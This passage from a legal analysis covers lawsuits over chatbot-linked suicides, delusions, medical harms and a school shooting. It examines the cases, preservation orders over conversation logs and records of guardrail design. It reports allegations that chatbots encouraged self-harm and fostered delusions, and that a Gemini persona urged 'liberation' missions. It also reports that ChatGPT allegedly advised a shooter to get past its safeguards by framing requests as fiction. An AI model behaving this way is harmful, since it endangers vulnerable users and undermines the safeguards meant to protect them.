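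Supporters of both sides have described this part of the ruling in stronger terms than Conway used. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, says the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention. Conway only declined to rule that they were speech without hearing more. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory" and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

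Conway dismissed one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Under Florida law that claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct here happened entirely on a screen. It was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not there to see it. The claim concerned Garcia's own distress, so its dismissal did not affect her claims over her son's death.

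Garcia alleged negligence per se under a Florida statute that prohibits simulating sexual activity online for children under 16. Conway allowed the claim, although neither side had properly explained whether typed messages could count as simulating sexual activity. She also allowed a claim for unjust enrichment, based on the boy's subscription fees and the personal data that the company had allegedly used to train its models.

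The parties settled in January 2026. As FIRE points out, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and the settlement ended any chance of a later appeal. Other judges may follow Conway's order but do not have to. When the order came out, Eric Goldman's blog suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such suits will end.

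### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. According to the motion attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the Raines claim strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with unfair business practice and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safeguards.

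OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It relies on the chat history and also argues that Adam misused the product and broke its terms of use.

The misuse defence is unlikely to defeat the whole case, because it works only if the misuse was unforeseeable. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which suggests the company expected some users to try. Evidence that a user deliberately bypassed a safeguard would help OpenAI more, because that is harder to foresee than a distressed teenager typing what he feels.

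OpenAI's terms also require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. A breach of that rule may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps, because the Raines can ask what the company did to check its users' ages. A contract also binds a child less firmly than an adult. In *Garcia*, the mother cancelled any contract her son had made as a minor, and Judge Conway accepted this for the purpose of letting the unjust enrichment claim proceed.

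OpenAI's best point is Adam's history of suicidal thoughts, which supports the argument that he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But an injured person's vulnerability alone is generally no defence. If Adam described his history to ChatGPT, his parents can also use those messages to help show that the danger was apparent.

### The coordinated California cases

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025. Their plaintiffs asked the California courts to put all eight cases before one judge, and OpenAI agreed. The Raines, whose case was the oldest, and First County Bank objected. The bank is suing as executor for the 83-year-old woman killed in the Connecticut murder-suicide.

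Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 and added four later suits. The twelve cases in JCCP 5431 are *Raine*, *Shamblin*, *Fox*, *Madden*, *Brooks*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin*, *First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. Murphy paused all of them until the courts appointed a judge to run the group. During the pause, the parties could not file discovery motions or argue further about whether the complaints were legally sufficient, but they still had to try to settle existing disputes over documents. His order set no trial date, and the appointed judge can still send cases to separate juries after the shared preparation.

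Five of the first eight cases concern deaths by suicide, of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, the plaintiffs survived and say that ChatGPT caused them to have delusions. According to the motion, all eight involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's human mannerisms, flattery, constant availability, pressure to keep talking, and memory of intimate details. Their lawyers expect to question at least 20 company witnesses and 15 experts, and to collect terabytes of records.

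The motion attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, including Adam Raine. This is the lawyers' label, and it helps their argument that the cases belong together. At trial, experts would have to show that each person had such a disorder and that ChatGPT caused it.

More suits have followed, including several over mass shootings. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports one by a Canadian mother over her daughter's suicide.

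### The federal murder-suicide case

A federal suit also concerns the Connecticut deaths, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it. Under the Colorado River doctrine, a federal court may do either in exceptional circumstances when a parallel state case will resolve the same dispute. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Seeborg found that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, partly because the alleged harms differ.

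OpenAI now has to defend itself in two court systems over the same events, though the ruling doesn't address fault. Arguments about the California complaints were on hold in February, so a federal judge might be the first to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

### The Gemini cases

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California over the death of his son Jonathan, aged 36. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the complaint. Jonathan started using Gemini in August 2025. After he switched to its voice mode, it allegedly adopted a persona he had not asked for, called him its husband and sent him on missions to "liberate" it. Fortune (2026) reports that one mission was to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. Jonathan died by suicide in October. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google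 LLC*, the family also alleges that his account set off 38 flags for sensitive queries and that nobody intervened.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini made clear it was an AI and that the company designs it not to suggest self-harm. A spokesperson called the conversations a long fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. That description may explain why Gemini stayed in character, but it is risky for Google because the family argues that Jonathan had stopped treating the story as fiction. The family wants the court to award damages and order changes to Gemini's design.

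In May, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, 2026, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*). Google says the allegations about design are really complaints about output (MLex, 2026, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026.

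A newer suit will raise some of the same issues. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over her conversations with Gemini on a school-issued laptop. According to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, Gemini told her that she had several serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and advised her on hiding her distress. Her father stopped her in time. The case has since moved to federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

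Because the girl survived, she can claim for her own emotional distress, which avoids one of the problems that defeated Garcia's claim. She can also testify about what she believed and why she kept returning to the assistant. In the suits over deaths, lawyers have to reconstruct this from messages and from relatives who often didn't know about the messages. The girl's suit also relies on a California companion chatbot statute that took effect in 2026.

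### Medical advice

Three suits filed against OpenAI in California in 2026 concern people who allegedly followed ChatGPT's advice about their health. A Florida pastor says the advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The parents of a 19-year-old student say he died of an accidental overdose after ChatGPT advised him to combine drugs (Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

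Causation is simpler in these cases than in the suicide cases because nobody meant to come to harm. The patient relied on the advice, and the advice was allegedly wrong. Plaintiffs will still need medical evidence for the details. The pastor, for example, would have to show that seeing a doctor sooner could have prevented the embolism, and the student's parents would have to show what he took and whether he would have taken it without the advice.

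The product claim is harder because a dosing schedule is information, which the approach in *Garcia* leaves outside product liability. The families could argue instead that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse such requests or send users to a doctor.

The epilepsy and overdose suits also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Law360 reports that Pennsylvania made a similar accusation against Character Technologies in May 2026, over characters that allegedly claimed to be licensed and gave licence numbers. The theory attracts claimants because it treats the advice as a professional act and does not require the assistant to be a product. It fits Pennsylvania's allegations better than the families', though, because a character that invents a licence number is posing as a doctor. A general assistant that answers a question about tablets may be doing much the same as a medical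 website, except that it tailors the answer to one patient. The comparison is weaker the more closely ChatGPT tailored the schedule to this woman's condition.

### Product or service?

Claimants can argue that courts already distinguish an app from the messages it carries. In 2023 a federal judge in California compared some functions of social media platforms to tangible property and allowed product claims over them. A state judge that year thought Facebook was more like a service, but did not consider its recommendation algorithm. A company could add an age check, a parental alert or a limit on session length without changing any idea it wants to express. It is also better placed than a family to find faults in the design and to spread the cost of injuries among its customers.

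Google responds in *Gavalas* that the injury came from Gemini's words. Gemini's alleged romance and its claims to need liberating consisted of words, and a complaint about flattery is likewise about an assistant's words. Each reply also depends on what the user typed, so the output may differ from user to user in a way that a mass-produced chair does not.

The point about variable output is the weaker of the two, because a medicine also affects patients differently and is still a product. A developer can measure how often a model encourages a delusion across thousands of test conversations and change the model if the rate is too high. The point about words is much stronger, especially when the user was an adult. The lack of age checks helped Garcia's case, but such checks would have made no difference to a man of 36. His father's best design argument is probably based on the 38 flags. If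 Google's system detected danger that often and still let the conversations continue, the fault lies in how the system responded, which a court could assess without judging any particular statement by the chatbot.

### Speech or conduct?

The companies rely on their users' rights, so it does not matter that, as Conway noted, a chatbot is not a person and has no rights. Someone who asks an assistant about religion or politics has an interest in the answer whether or not a human wrote it. If machine-written text had no protection, a state could ban assistants from criticising the governor. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Companion chatbots use all of these devices.

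Claimants reply that the First Amendment protects expression, and that no one at the companies chose what the chatbots said to Sewell Setzer or Jonathan Gavalas. They also say they are suing over conduct. A widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

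A company could try to supply what was missing in *Garcia* by showing that its staff decide what the assistant should say, write its instructions and train it to prefer some answers. This evidence would make the output look more like the company's expression, but it would also help a claimant prove that the company controlled the output and could have prevented the harm. If the company instead emphasised how little anyone can predict or control the replies, it would weaken its argument that they are its expression.

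The defamation cases rest on the assumption that a company can be liable for some output even if it is speech. For speech that encourages violence, liability in American law generally depends on whether the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. That test is very hard to apply to a program. If only a human's intention counts, claimants would lose nearly every case to which the test applies, however careless the company had been. Garcia's lawyers argue that the output is not speech because no human intended it. If a court disagreed with them, the lack of human intention would become a serious obstacle for claimants.

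A court may not need to decide the First Amendment question in claims over design, because it can order damages for ignoring repeated warnings of self-harm without disapproving of an idea. This seems the most promising way for claimants to avoid the constitutional question, but it works only if they can show that the omission caused the harm. Google instead uses the difficulty of that question to argue against product claims. According to MLex, it says courts have consistently rejected such claims over content and so avoided "difficult" First Amendment questions.

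### Section 230

Conway's list of the defendants' main arguments in *Garcia* does not include Section 230's protection for content supplied by others.

A company could argue that an assistant only rearranges material supplied by others, such as its training text and the user's prompts. The argument is most plausible for companion apps, where users write and share many of the character descriptions. If a user created a cruel character, the company might say that the cruelty came from that user.

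The statute's wording makes this difficult because it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing material as a content provider. A company whose model composes a new sentence seems at least partly responsible for it. Garcia anticipated the point about user-made characters, alleging in her complaint that they rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. The defence would be stronger for an assistant that quotes a web page accurately and names it, because someone else wrote the words.

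### Does the user's own act break the chain?

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide or crime, because the act is that other person's decision and often has several causes. After a suicide, the person who made the decision cannot be questioned. In *Garcia* the defence could have pointed to the boy's diagnosis, the loss of his phone and his therapist's view that social media was to blame. Judge Conway did not have to weigh any of this, because her negligence ruling concerned only whether the defendants owed a duty.

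Claimants can fairly reply that a foreseeable act does not usually break the chain of causation if it is the very thing the defendant should have guarded against. A company that builds safeguards against suicide can hardly call a user's suicide unforeseeable. A long-standing exception also applies when the defendant caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse, which helps explain why so many complaints allege delusions. In *Gavalas*, the family says that Gemini created the beliefs Jonathan acted on, and that his decision was therefore not independent of it.

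The exception is less useful if the person was already ill. The family must then separate what the assistant added from what would have happened anyway, and neither the log nor the opinion of a psychiatrist who never met the person can establish this with much certainty. A long record of suicidal thoughts before the first chat helps the company. The family has a much better case if the person had no such history and their beliefs first appeared in the log and grew more extreme over several weeks.

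The four coordinated suits that use negligence per se rely instead on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblin family adds manslaughter, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes. The aiding-suicide offence shows that California law does not treat a suicide as the dead person's act alone. But the word "deliberately" creates the same problem for the families as the incitement test. They would have to prove that a person or company meant to encourage the death, and evidence that OpenAI released ChatGPT too early would show carelessness at most.

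The problem arises twice when a user kills someone else, because the assistant must have influenced the user and the user must then have chosen to attack. But the victim's family does not face the defences that OpenAI uses against the Raines. In the Connecticut case, any misuse of ChatGPT or breach of its terms of use was by the son, not the 83-year-old woman he killed. Her estate's case will depend much more on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the danger to her, and a jury would look for evidence of that in what her son had typed.

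## Conversation logs

An assistant generates each reply anew, so a reply that nobody saved may be impossible to recover, as Riehl and Walters found. In the lawsuits over users' deaths, the user cannot testify, so the log is often the only direct evidence of what the user and the assistant wrote to each other.

### What a useful log contains

The EU AI Act requires logs for some systems, but most companies decide for themselves what to store. A dated transcript is enough to show that an assistant gave a dangerous answer, but a claimant who wants to show why it did, or what the company could have done about it, needs log data that the user never saw.

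| Field | What it could prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images from both sides, with blocked replies marked | What the user asked and saw | Whether the user believed it |
| Time of each message | Whether the advice came before the injury, and how long the conversation had lasted | What happened away from the screen |
| Model version and the deployer's hidden instructions | Which version gave the reply, and whether the deployer's wording contributed | Whether a rerun would give the same reply |
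| Saved memories | What the system had stored about the user, such as an age | Whether any employee knew |
| Retrieved sources | Whether an error came from a web page or from the model | Whether the company should have checked the page |
| Classifier scores | When the system rated a message as dangerous | Whether the rating was right |
| Actions taken | Whether the company blocked a reply, showed a crisis number or alerted a reviewer | Whether that was enough |

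The customer who mixed bleach and limescale remover already has the chat, so the hidden instructions could be more useful to her as evidence. If the shop had instructed the model never to discourage a sale, she could argue that the shop's wording caused the answer. The retrieved sources might show that the mistake came from a supplier's product page, which would give her another company to sue.

Less visible log fields, such as stored memories, can show what information a system held about a user. The *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine*, by Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". If the log contains these entries, OpenAI will struggle to argue that its system had no information about his age, although they would not prove that any employee read them.

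The complaint also describes scores from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that rates text and images for categories such as self-harm and violence. The classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, so more than half scored 50% or less. A jury would want to know what score OpenAI's staff treated as serious at the time.

The complaint presents these scores as recorded by OpenAI's systems while Adam was typing. But OpenAI also offers the Moderation API to outside developers, so anyone who has the messages can score them later. Scores stored by the live system are evidence that OpenAI had a warning, while scores that lawyers produced afterwards show only what the tool could detect. OpenAI's timestamped log of the scores would show which kind these are.

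Adam's last photograph, which showed the means he was about to use, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. The Raines can use the score to criticise the safeguard, since they say the same technology had recognised his injuries in earlier pictures. But the score also helps OpenAI answer any suggestion that it ignored an alarm set off by the photograph.

### Counting the same conversations twice

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

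Both counts could be right, and they probably overlap. OpenAI counts a reply that gives a suicide hotline number as a referral, and the family may count the same reply as a mention of suicide. ChatGPT also tends to write much longer messages than its users, which may explain part of the sixfold difference. A jury can therefore learn little from the 1,275 mentions about whether ChatGPT encouraged him.

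The trend in flagged messages is better evidence for the family. The complaint says the number rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam's overall use also grew, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, so flagged messages may have stayed about the same share of the total. That doesn't help OpenAI much, because 20 messages a week about self-harm from one boy are alarming whatever else he was writing about.

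OpenAI's hundred referrals need the same scrutiny. In one exchange quoted in the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave it there. If the quotation is accurate and fair, earlier referrals do not seem to make up for that reply, because he was describing a way to be rescued.

OpenAI itself has given a reason not to rely on the total. In a blog post published the day the Raines sued, and quoted in their complaint, it said its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave the example of ChatGPT pointing to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, giving an answer that went against the safeguards. A log of such a conversation would contain plenty of good referrals even though the safeguards later failed.

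In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In an unredacted version made public on 7 December, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*).

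The plaintiffs also claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for the shooter to get. According to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI responds that after a run of cautious replies, she wrote that she disliked the new models and would use a different AI tool. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

### Why refusals do not settle the matter

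An assistant that refuses a dangerous request nine times and answers it on the tenth has still given the user the help they wanted.

Refusals also accumulate when a user keeps rewording a request, so a log may contain dozens of them before the assistant answers. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If so, some of the 1,800 refusals may have come just before ChatGPT answered a reworded version of the same request.

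The significance of the 1,800 refusals also depends on what OpenAI counted. Its newer models often give what it calls a safe completion, which answers the part of a request that seems harmless and leaves out the rest. A program that searches the log for phrases such as "I can't help with that" could count such a reply as a refusal even if the part it answered was useful to an attacker. The shooter also had two accounts, because OpenAI banned the first in June 2025, and a jury would need to know whether the total covers both. It would also need the total number of prompts, since 1,800 refusals would be 90% of 2,000 prompts but less than 2% of 100,000.

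The 1,800 refusals may even help the plaintiffs. Each one suggests that ChatGPT treated a prompt as one it should not answer, so together they are evidence that OpenAI's system encountered many warning signs. OpenAI's main legal argument does not depend on the number of refusals. The company argues that it has no duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. If the court rejects that argument, OpenAI will have to explain why so many refusals did not make the danger foreseeable.

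Still, the count helps OpenAI's defence somewhat. Negligence law requires reasonable care rather than perfection, and 1,800 refusals suggest that OpenAI's safeguards often worked. The refusals are also some evidence against the victims' claim that the company aided and abetted the shooter. The drop in her use is relevant to causation, because she may have found what she wanted in another company's product, or she may have left because she already had it. The dates in the log would help to show which happened.

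An analysis that starts from the few replies the plaintiffs say contributed to the attack would be more useful than either side's totals. For each reply, an expert could use the log to find how often ChatGPT had refused the same request, how the shooter reworded it, which model finally answered and how any classifier scored the exchange.

### Who can read the log

Families often start by searching a phone or laptop. The Raines say OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices.

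Victims of an attack have no such device to search. In September, Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, announced the province's own suit in California and said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The executor in the Connecticut murder-suicide has a similar problem, because the conversations took place in the son's account, not that of the woman he killed. Such claimants may have to wait for discovery to see a full transcript, and they may not get that far if their complaint is too vague about what the assistant said.

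Chats that the parties quote in court papers can become public. OpenAI and Altman asked for the Tumbler Ridge chats to stay sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, refused on 3 December 2026. The public normally has access to US court filings, and Corley held that the defendants had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed this access. According to The Canadian Press, she called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the media had already made many of the conversations public.

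OpenAI had pointed to the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI's "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law also failed. The motions had been pending for more than a month, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest.

The argument with the widest consequences concerned the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that bars certain services from disclosing the contents of their users' communications. Courts have generally found that it has no exception for civil subpoenas. If it covered chatbots, a company might be able to refuse to give a user's chats to an injured third party. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI also had not shown that it lacked the power to consent to disclosure itself, IT之家 reports.

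The second point is strong because the Act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. A person who types into ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own program, whereas an email company carries messages between other people. But Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to make its case in a dispute about sealing. Another company could argue the point more fully when a claimant demands logs in discovery.

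At the plaintiffs' request, Corley allowed narrow redactions of "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives and other weapons and, according to IT之家, of material about living people. She gave the parties 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing the weapons conversations under seal, and ordered the release of the rest on 8 December. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley called ChatGPT's response to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases".

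Outsiders can now check some of the quotations, but the order covers only the shooter's chats that appear in court filings, so nobody outside the case can verify the count of 1,800 refusals. The weapons passages may also be where a single unsafe reply did the most harm. Still, keeping them from the public seems right, since publishing instructions for making explosives could help another attacker, and the judge and jury can read them anyway.

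### The order to stop deleting

The most detailed rulings on keeping logs come from a copyright case that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The Times and other publishers want to use the logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduces their work. An injury suit against OpenAI would depend on the same systems for storing and deleting logs.

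A company that is being sued must keep relevant evidence, including evidence it would normally delete. At a conference in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep every log. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. But on 13 May she told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order included chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase or had a statutory right to have erased, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan point out in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

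OpenAI asked her to reconsider two days later. Her order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), records the publishers' allegation that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of the logs since the Times sued. She denied the request but allowed OpenAI to ask again, because she did not yet have enough information to decide whether the burden was proportionate or whether deleting logs would bias a later sample.

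In June, Judge Sidney Stein kept the preservation order in place. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users want to delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Similar reasoning could apply to injury suits. A teenager hiding a conversation from his parents, or a man planning an attack, has more reason to delete it than someone who asked for a recipe. If many such users delete their chats, the surviving logs will understate how often assistants give harmful replies.

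On 9 October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty under the order to preserve new logs. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continue preserving logs from certain accounts linked to listed internet domains. Maatman and colleagues conclude that a company can get out of a broad order if it offers a narrower one and documents what preservation costs.

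### Twenty million conversations

The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works, a selection that National Law Review (2026) calls "cherry-picked". Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). In December she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had still not shown how the sample put users' privacy at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

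Stein upheld her ruling in January 2026. He agreed that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order gave users enough protection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Conversations without copied articles are also useful because they are needed to calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles.

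In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing logs from before and after a safeguard was introduced is a good way to measure its effect. The families suing OpenAI could ask for logs from before and after each change in how ChatGPT handles self-harm.

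The Raines could not rely on anonymous samples alone, though, because they have to prove what ChatGPT told Adam in particular. Anonymous logs would help show whether other users received similar replies, and therefore whether OpenAI should have known about the problem.

### When logs are missing

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for its handling of evidence. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer logs and nearly all logs from its API, the service through which other companies use its models. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed logs in a way that made them unsearchable on at least 24 occasions since the Times sued.

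The publishers say the deletions continued after Wang's order and affected the sample itself. OpenAI allegedly had to replace more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, these replacements made up about 9% of the sample, rounded up to 10% in the motion. The publishers argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages, the kind most likely to draw on current news articles.

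OpenAI first delivered the sample of 20 million conversations in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version a week later. Careless redaction could also weaken the evidence in an injury suit, where identifying details such as an age, a school or a diagnosis may be what shows that the danger was foreseeable.

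The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its logs. They say it already had 78 million de-identified conversations while it was telling the court how expensive it would be to prepare a sample of 20 million. OpenAI had told the court that the larger set came from the same pool as the sample. In its August reply to the motion, OpenAI said the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and sought an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its conduct as routine for such a heavily fought case. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling.

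The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying. They also want her to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what she can do about lost electronic evidence. It applies only if the party had a duty to keep the evidence and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and if the evidence cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order what is needed to repair that harm. She can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if she finds that the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of it. Disobeying a court order is a separate ground for sanctions, which is why so much of the motion is about the order of 13 May.

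Rule 37 sets a much stricter test for an adverse inference than *Moffatt*, where the airline's failure to file documents was enough. A company that deletes a chat on its usual schedule, before it has reason to expect a suit, has probably broken no duty to preserve evidence. OpenAI's lawyer told the court in May 2026 that even conversations marked for deletion are kept for 30 days. If a user deleted his chats and his family learns six weeks after his death that he had confided in ChatGPT, the log may be gone, and Rule 37 will probably not help them. The coordinated California cases are in state court, which has its own rules on lost evidence.

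### Retention and privacy

OpenAI describes its limits on sharing logs as a way to protect users, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. This explanation is partly self-serving, but the privacy concern is real. People tell assistants about their illnesses, affairs and debts. Very few of the users whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep probably had any connection to newspapers. A store of deleted conversations is also an obvious target for hackers. Users who don't trust the delete button may be less willing to mention suicidal thoughts, so the assistant couldn't refer them to help.

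OpenAI's statements elsewhere have made its position harder to defend. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit on the grounds that users had agreed it might disclose their prompts to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action, filed in September, which alleges that workers at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. Showing a chat to a contractor is different from handing it to an opponent in court. But if a company relies on users' consent to share chats with contractors, it will find it harder to argue that disclosing them in court betrays those users.

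Keeping every log permanently seems excessive, but companies would lose some of the most important evidence if they deleted logs whenever users asked. Maatman and colleagues recommend systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. For injury claims, a company could pause deletion for one account after a complaint, a ban or a series of high self-harm scores, restrict who can open the log, and keep it until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

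This would protect most users' privacy, but it depends heavily on the classifier. If Adam Raine's last photograph did score 0%, it would not have triggered a hold, although his earlier messages might have. The company would also create a list of its most distressed users, some of whom would have good reasons to want their chats erased.

Other parts of the log are much easier to keep. Records of model versions, filter settings and the standard instructions given to the model, with the dates each changed, usually contain nothing about users, so privacy is no reason to delete them. An expert could use those records and the family's own copy of the chat to reconstruct much of what the company's log would have shown.

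## Records of how the guardrails were designed

A conversation log can prove that a safeguard failed. To decide whether anyone was at fault, a court also needs to know what the company meant the safeguard to do, what alternatives it considered and why it chose that design. Design records contain this information, but claimants rarely see them before discovery. The Raines, for example, have had to build much of their case from rules that OpenAI published.

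### Seven layers and their records

Developers first *train* a model by showing it examples of good and bad replies, or by rewarding the replies that reviewers prefer, until it tends to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post published the day the Raines sued, that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language. Training records include the reviewers' instructions, the sample replies and notes on what changed between versions. These are evidence of what the developers wanted, which may differ from what the model does.

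*Written behaviour rules* set out how the model should respond to each kind of request. OpenAI publishes its rulebook, the Model Spec. The drafts and staff comments for each version are usually more useful to a court than the final text because they give the reasons for the rules.

The *system prompt* is the set of hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The hardware shop could have taken an afternoon to add a line telling the model not to advise on mixing cleaning products. A shop that never added the line could hardly argue that doing so was too expensive. The prompt's version history would show who last edited it.

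The company sets the *classifier* score at which the system blocks a reply or takes some other action. The key document is the analysis behind that threshold, with estimates of how many dangerous messages the system would miss and how many harmless ones it would flag.

*Whole-session monitoring* checks a conversation for patterns that no single message reveals. A question about medicine doses means something different when the person asking it wrote an hour earlier that she wanted to die. The design document should list the warning signs and say how far back the monitoring goes.

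*Age checks* range from asking for a birthday to inspecting identity documents. They protect minors only if the service treats users identified as minors differently, so the useful record is the list of those differences. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "historically" specified a single ideal behaviour for all users and had added protections for known minors as ChatGPT grew.

A *session cut-off* ends or pauses the conversation. If the company has one, there will be a rule for triggering it. If not, there may be minutes of a meeting where someone proposed one and others rejected it. Those minutes would probably be more useful to a claimant's lawyer than any other document on this list.

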